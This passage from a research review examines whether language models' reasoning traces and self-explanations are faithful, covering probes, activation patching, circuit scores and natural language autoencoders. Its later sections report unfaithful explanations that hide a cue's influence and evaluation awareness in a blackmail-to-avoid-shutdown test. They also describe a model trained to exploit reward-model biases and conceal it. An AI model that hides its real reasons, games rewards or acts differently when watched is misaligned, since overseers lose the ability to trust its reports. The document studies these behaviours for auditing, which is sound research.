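*measured rate = true rate × chance of detecting a concept that is there + (1 − true rate) × chance of detecting one that is not*

Suppose, for illustration, that Patchscopes detects 80% of the concepts that are present and wrongly reports 20% of those that are absent. The measured 68.8% for Gemma-2-27B would then correspond to a true rate of about 81%, and the 48.4% for Gemma-2-2B to about 47%. If Patchscopes wrongly reported 40% of absent concepts instead, the true rates would be about 72% and 21%. The order of the two models stays the same, but the gap grows from 34 points to 51. If the error rates also differ between models, even the order is uncertain. A larger model might score better partly because it writes better descriptions of its hidden states.

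*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, descriptions of a model's activations contained only information that another model could have worked out from the original input. If this is also true of the descriptions NeuroFaith uses, it is partly comparing the model's explanation with another guess about the same question, and the two could agree even if neither describes the model's computation.

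Even a correct description does not show that the model used the concept, and neither does a successful probe. The erasure test for news and legal documents gives better evidence of use because erasing a concept changes the answer's probability. But the concepts in that test are closely tied to the labels. If articles about business usually have the label "business", erasing the concept may also erase the model's representation of the label. The concept would then look important however the model had reached its decision.

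Bhan and colleagues compared NeuroFaith with two older measures. One is based on editing the input, and the other compares the parts of the model or input that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings, which suggests that its readings contain some useful information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for testing how reliably existing measures assess the faithfulness of reasoning traces.

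### When the answer forms

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning trace, the trace cannot have produced that answer. Researchers can look for this by training probes to predict the answer from the model's activations at each point in the trace.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found the opposite pattern in simple arithmetic. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. It writes that B is 5, substitutes this into the first equation and gets A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

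Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe identified A in 17.9% of cases and B in 50.5%. During the trace, accuracy for both reached almost 100%, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the number. Eight other models, including one with 34 billion parameters, behaved similarly. When a variable was not needed for the answer, no probe identified its value more than 44% of the time, so Qwen may not have worked it out.

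Another experiment used activation patching, copying activations from a problem with a different answer. Patching the written reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the original question had little effect, so the model was relying on what it had written. The activations that mattered were mostly in the current equation or the last one that contained a number the model needed.

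This does not contradict the addition example. Kudo and colleagues found that the model computes 2 + 3 at the point shown in the trace, but they did not examine how it does the addition. A trace can show the steps in the right order while leaving out how the model carries out each one, and a model asked afterwards how it did a step might still invent a method. The result is most convincing for problems like these, which the researchers designed to need several steps.

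On easier questions, models often reach an answer internally much sooner. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by giving the text so far to a second model, which could decline to guess if the text did not yet indicate an answer.

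On MMLU, where many questions require only recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the text revealed the answer. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe put more than 90% probability on the same option throughout. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

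On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the second model's rates of improvement over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the benchmarks was smaller, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been performative.

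Boppana and colleagues report that moments when a model appears to change its mind were not just for show. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of R1's steps in MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in its other MMLU traces. That difference is real but smaller than implied by the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The moments also did not reliably coincide with the shifts themselves.

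Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the timing of internal and written answers in nine models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At each step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps overall, with a range of 4% to 92% across tasks. Most of the mismatches they detected came after the internal signal had settled, while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one.

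Models also make early decisions outside exam questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would use a tool from its activations before it had written anything. By changing those activations, they reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

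An early probe can succeed even if the model has not settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), the probes seemed to detect concepts that determine the answer, such as "impossible" for a question about anachronisms, rather than the answer itself. The researchers could also predict the answers of the one reasoning model they tried, but had little success changing them. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a decision that formed late. For the first three-quarters of the trace, probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone, but they reached 0.976 at the end. By then, the activations may simply have contained a decision that the model had already written down.

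### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

A model may have a rough estimate of its answer before it writes out its steps and still need those steps to reach the answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B uses the steps it writes when adding three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might be able to do it with or without using those steps. To add 111 and 435, the model writes that it adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

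The researchers changed one number in the trace and recorded what the model wrote next. If they changed 511 to 611 just before the model added 30, a model that relied on the step would write 641. Across five kinds of step and 256 problems, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time on average. At one step near the end, the model only had to copy the final sum, but it still wrote the original sum about half the time.

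They then let the model continue freely after such a change and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. Both are consistent with a model that uses its trace. In the remaining 23.3% it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step that hid the error, or by ignoring what it had written. The researchers count these as justifications of an answer the model already had. They add that some of the explicit corrections may also have been justifications, since the model could have corrected the changed number because it would not lead to that answer.

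These figures may underestimate how much the model normally relies on its trace, because the model may detect an obvious error and disregard it. Kang and colleagues tested this on the step where the model adds the tens. They recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other problems with unaltered traces, then imposed those weights while the model processed an altered trace. The model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% with its own attention weights. With weights taken from other altered traces, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the weights did not by itself cause the increase.

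At this step, the model usually seems to read the previous sum from its trace, but it can often produce the next sum without doing so. This is much like the Berlin example, where the model could either read the answer or recall it.

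## How reliable the internal evidence is

A trace of a model's computation can expose an error in the model's explanation only if the trace is right. To produce a trace, researchers choose which parts of the model to alter, what to put in their place and how to score the result. These choices can create an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention maps must pass the same tests as any other explanation, and this requirement applies equally to activation patching and attribution graphs.

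### Whether an explanation reuses the cause of the answer

*What Would Falsify It?* (Arshia Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) tests whether a model reuses the computation that produced an answer when it explains that answer. The text of the explanation isn't enough to determine this, because a model might use the real cause while writing and never name it.

The test needs answers with a known cause, so Eftekharizadeh put a cue before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The cue was a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Adding the cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B.

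The models then had to complete the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations credited the expert in only 6.4% of items for Qwen3-8B and at most 1.8% for each of the other three models, including a smaller Llama added later. X was always the cued answer, so a model that had chosen a different answer still had to defend the cued one.

### Three signs of reuse and their controls

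Researchers commonly rely on three signs that a computation uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh argues that each can appear for other reasons and needs its own control:

| Sign | Apparent evidence of reuse | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | These components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type and layer |
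| Transport | Activations copied from the answer's run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run whose cue named another option |
| Recovery | A direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named, and editing it has an effect | The fitting procedure finds directions with an effect whatever they encode | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

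The evidence for reuse is what remains after subtracting the control:

*specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched null*

A matched null is an intervention as similar as possible to the real one, but without information about which option the cue named.

Attribution worked well on the answers. In a pilot with a different cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. On the explanations, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh required, and the effect was too weak to measure reliably.

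Nearly all of the effect in the transport test came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which run they came from. Activations from the original answer's run moved the model's prediction at the start of the explanation by 0.194, and activations from a run whose cue named another option moved it by 0.189. A study that reported only the 0.194 could have presented it as evidence that the model uses its earlier reasoning.

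### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

For the recovery test, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predict how the activations change when the cue names a different option. These directions explained 94% to 97% of the variation on questions left out of the fitting. Editing the activations along such a direction tests whether the explanation depends on that direction. An effect of 1 would mean the edit moved the prediction as far as rewriting the cue does.

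In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the cue. This was still reliably above zero and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. From these two results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

The result failed against a stricter null. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which options the cues had named, then ran the same fitting procedure on the same activations. Erasing the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, but a rule fixed in advance required the null to account for clearly less than half. Subtracting the null's effect leaves a specificity of only about 0.0007 to 0.0011. Erasing the original direction and erasing the scrambled-label direction changed the activations by about the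 same amount, which rules out a larger edit as the reason the null reproduced so much of the effect.

This control may be too strict. Scrambling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, including the differences caused by the cue. The scrambled direction mixes those differences, so it could still carry some information about the cue, and subtracting its effect might remove part of a real one. Eftekharizadeh describes the comparison as a stress test that does not fully isolate the cue's identity. Even so, the experiment shows that an accurate direction with a statistically significant effect is weak evidence that a model uses what the direction encodes.

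Results from the other two original models gave even less support. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the largest reliable effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the effect of rewriting the cue.

### The one result that passed

Llama-3.2-1B, the model added later, passed one version of the test. This version replaced the activation's value along the direction with the value from a run with a different cue, instead of erasing the direction. The effect was 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of rewriting the cue, and it exceeded both nulls in all three repetitions.

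This pass is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. A larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents. Second, the original cue agreed with the answer the model had to explain, while the replacement cue contradicted it, so the model may have responded to the disagreement rather than to the particular option.

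Results from the same model also show why Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the final data. Erasing the direction had a promising effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to choose the design, but the effect on the test questions was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

The failed tests don't show that explanations ignore the real cause of an answer. The edits changed one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The cue was still in the prompt while the model explained its answer, so the model could have used it directly through attention. The relevant information might also be spread across several positions or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh therefore records a failed test as "not established" rather than "absent".

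### Directions that work by a side route

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole attention head or MLP, but it can produce an effect by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons:

*neurons = (x, 0, x)*

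*output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third*

The third neuron carries the signal. The first has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The patch splits the first neuron's difference of 4 between the two, changing the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patched direction therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, although the patch did not change the third neuron, which carries the input to the output.

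Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to the store that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. Patching one such direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP, including that direction, strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, patching the rest cut the preference by only 13.5%.

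A direction trained in the residual stream did much better. It reversed the model's preference, with a reduction of 140.7%, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same removal. The method can therefore find real structure, but we can't tell from its score alone whether it has.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the removal check to the tiny network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The check removes 80% of that neuron's effect too, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without flipping an answer, because several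 components often contribute to the same answer.

The reply shows that the removal check can't identify an illusion by itself. It does not explain why one direction should have a much larger effect than the whole MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a general answer. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, then for small changes:

*effect of one part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole*

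Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In the tiny network, patching the third neuron changes the output by +4, and so does patching the misleading direction. Patching the remaining direction, which combines the first two neurons with opposite signs, changes it by −4. These changes add up to +4, the effect of patching all three neurons.

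Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to DAS training, which usually rewards ever larger effects. On a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside every learned direction, an easy check because it requires no training.

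This kind of inflation concerns directions that researchers train to have an effect. Van Dort and Heuss patched whole heads and MLPs, so this inflation does not apply to their findings about which components produce citations.

### Circuit scores that change with the test

A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. To test one, they ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For the task with Mary and John, the score uses the logit difference between the correct name and the other one:

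*score = logit difference with only the circuit / logit difference of the full model × 100%*

The study that identified GPT-2's circuit for this task reported a score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with reasonable variations of the method. These differed in whether components or connections were ablated, whether the ablated activations were replaced with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether this was done at all positions or only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the circuit's description had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a stronger preference for the correct name than the full model did.

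A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The scores for GPT-2's circuit also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still explain many prompts badly.

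Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Setting an activation to zero also destroys information that every prompt in the task shares, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit no longer has to supply it. A score such as "87% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts until the researcher specifies the ablation. They recommend describing the procedure exactly and testing connections if the circuit consists of connections.

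### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Several circuits may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. That gives about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

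Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but less helpful for checking a self-explanation. A model's statement that it carried the 1 could agree with one adequate account of its computation and contradict another.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this could affect an audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a provider might offer a circuit as evidence. Mahale searched for GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components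 it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the second most common to late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in how large a circuit the settings allowed. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain real information, but two competent auditors could still disagree about which layers are responsible.

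Circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of small open models, for the task of copying a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers advise extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

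Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2 and found that it could not, because the circuits' outputs agreed barely more than chance would predict. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation helps to define the task, many of Mahale's circuits were solving different tasks. In that case, the 73.2% is a reason for researchers to agree on a method, and weaker evidence about how stable a circuit is once they do.

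A newer technique makes the search more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found in image-recognition models with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973, where 1 means identical. But random seeds were a minor source of disagreement in Mahale's data, where fixing the seed reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Choosing a single scoring measure helped most, but disagreement was still 59.4%.

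### What replacement models leave out

Attribution graphs have a different weakness, because they describe a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly. In the largest versions that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5% for their small research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs represent these errors as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one test, Claude refused a request, written in jumbled capital letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

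The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can also leave out the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for its answer showed little more than a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show how the model picked out 1945 as the correct option, because the model used attention to do this. The researchers report many cases where this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless". The problem is a particular concern for citations, because a model cannot use a document without attention.

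The researchers tested how similarly the two models work by making the same changes in each and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer after that. The graphs are therefore more reliable about broad steps, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, than about exactly how strongly one feature affects another many layers later. Where researchers have confirmed a step by altering the original model, as they did for Dallas to Texas, the evidence for it no longer depends only on the replacement model.

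Replacement models have improved since. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports one that matched a 0.6-billion-parameter model's next token 98.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% for Ameisen and colleagues' research model, because the earlier test left out the easiest prompts and the newer study used its own prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training replacement models and drawing attribution graphs, makes the method available to more researchers. The library still freezes attention, and its developers leave releasing replacements for larger models to future work.

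### Access, cost and scale

Activation patching and attribution graphs require reading and altering a model's activations, which companies rarely let outsiders do. Onweller and colleagues could not have patched the closed models whose citations they checked. Outsiders repeating Anthropic's work on Claude have to use an open model, which may behave differently. Eftekharizadeh ran one test on four models and got a different result in each.

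The work also takes a lot of computing time and human effort. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a replacement for Google's open model Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each model needs this training only once, but someone then has to interpret a graph for every answer. Even a trimmed graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

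Searching for circuits avoids the drawback of using a replacement model, but it can take a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level of detail Mahale used, and patching them one at a time would take that many runs for each prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which is faster but less exact.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than those in everyday use. Eftekharizadeh studied models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Makou and colleagues studied models with at most 1.4 billion, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Probes are easier to apply to large models than more detailed methods are, but they can't show which information a model uses.

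It is hard to predict whether these problems will be worse in larger models. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer went from two neurons to five. The number fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. Large language models have many more neurons and also learn many more tasks, and these experiments on toy networks don't show which effect would be stronger.

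## Training models to describe their own internal states

Interpreting a model's activations takes a lot of expert work, so several groups have trained models to do part of it and describe the results in words. These descriptions are as easy to read as ordinary self-explanations, but researchers can check them against the model's internals.

### Learning from interpretability experiments

The most direct approach is to run experiments on a model and then train it to predict the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question:

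- What does a direction in the activations respond to? The training answer is a short description, such as "city names". An automated procedure picks the description that best predicts where the direction is active in a set of texts.
- What happens if someone patches an activation? The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", patched in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.
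- What happens if someone removes a hint? They added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded the model's answers with and without it.

The model under study, called the target, stays fixed. The explainer, a second model that starts as a copy of the target, learns to give the recorded answers. For questions about directions and patching, the explainer receives the relevant vector in place of a word in its prompt.

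For the descriptions in the table below, the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the other model Qwen3-8B. For the other two tasks, they swapped roles.

| Task | Trained copy of the target | Other trained model | Untrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing directions (judge's score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the result of patching (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predicting the result of removing a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

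Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. This resembles the omissions in the hint tests. The trained copy's 83.4% shows that a model can learn to report such an influence. The copy trained on only one form of hint, so it may do worse with other influences.

Li and colleagues take the copy's lead over the other model as evidence of privileged access, which means that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B's directions just as well as the copy did, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn to convert the target's vectors into its own format from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers had trained that conversion beforehand. Much of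 the advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations, which a closely related model can also have.

The hint task may not require any access to the original decision. A copy of Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that answer with the hinted option. This would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hint mattered, but it is closer to repeating the experiment than to reporting how the original decision was made.

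After training on 0.8% of the data, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on describing directions and other vectors. Li and colleagues recommend checking its explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Li and colleagues needed an interpretability experiment to supply each training answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without these answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a single activation, *h*, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild *h*. Training minimises the error of this round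 trip:

*loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²*

The researchers report how much of the variation between activations survives:

*fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²*

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for Claude scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Plain copies of the target produced nonsense when given an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. The summaries' style persisted afterwards, and some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about how language models think may have too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce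 unknown biases.

Two models that train together might also develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They then tested whether a description could identify something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the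 time, and some of the lines were odd, but the result is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. In one case it seemed to infer this before the prompt mentioned vodka, and it still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data included prompts that had been translated into English but whose replies were left in the original language, and they later found matching data.

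In another case, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The mismatch alone showed that the answer had not come from the tool, but the NLA's output also indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for a number ending in 91 already active while the model read the problem.

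The best-known finding concerns whether the model believed it was being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read the NLA's description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour in coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

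The any-of-50 rule makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. If the 50 descriptions were independent, a 16% rate would require only about 0.35% of them to mention a test. A grader or verbaliser that was wrong once in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare sets of transcripts.

Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so they corroborated the measure in three ways:

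- They compared tests with real use. Awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- They added or subtracted a vector for being tested in the model's activations. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
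- They had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like real requests. Awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA responds to information about testing in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A chemistry question in the format of a well-known benchmark could activate the idea of a benchmark without affecting what the model does, and rewriting the question would weaken that activation too. The added vector also came from a prompt telling the model it was being tested, so an NLA that decoded the vector correctly would mention testing regardless of what the model believed.

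The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model's own text showed, and where the model had written down a suspicion, the descriptions of the tokens right next to it did not mention any suspicion.

An experiment with a known answer avoids some of this uncertainty. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the reason for the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. However, the NLA started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the knowledge the agent was looking for, and some of its clues might have come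 from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing.

### Why good reconstruction can come with false descriptions

NLAs often invent details. In the rhyme example, descriptions referred to phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than others.

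The training objective does not require descriptions to be true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Rome" for activations about Paris and "Paris" for activations about Rome, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both perfectly. Training on summaries beforehand makes such a simple swap unlikely, but the objective still allows smaller falsehoods. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, but that a wrong description can be sufficient too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately instead of using reconstruction to test the whole description.

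The opposite problem is that a true statement may earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activations of length 1. The smallest average error that a reconstructor can achieve from a description is:

*smallest error = 2 − 2 × ‖mean of the activations that fit the description‖*

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The mean of the four directions is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south halves the possibilities, but the mean of east and west is also zero, so the error is still 2.

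Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model compared each claim in the descriptions with the text that the activation came from, and rated 76% to 93% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported. The descriptions were still useful, because a second judge that saw only the description could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. When the researchers trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for the Claude models.

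The 76% to 93% range probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A text cannot support a claim about a plan the model has not yet carried out, so "the next line will end in rabbit" could count as unsupported even if it is true. But many of the errors were clearly made up. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names.

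Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found further evidence that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. All their main measures improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written.

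Adding a short final training stage, in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones, reduced false claims. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward might make a description more convincing without making its claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

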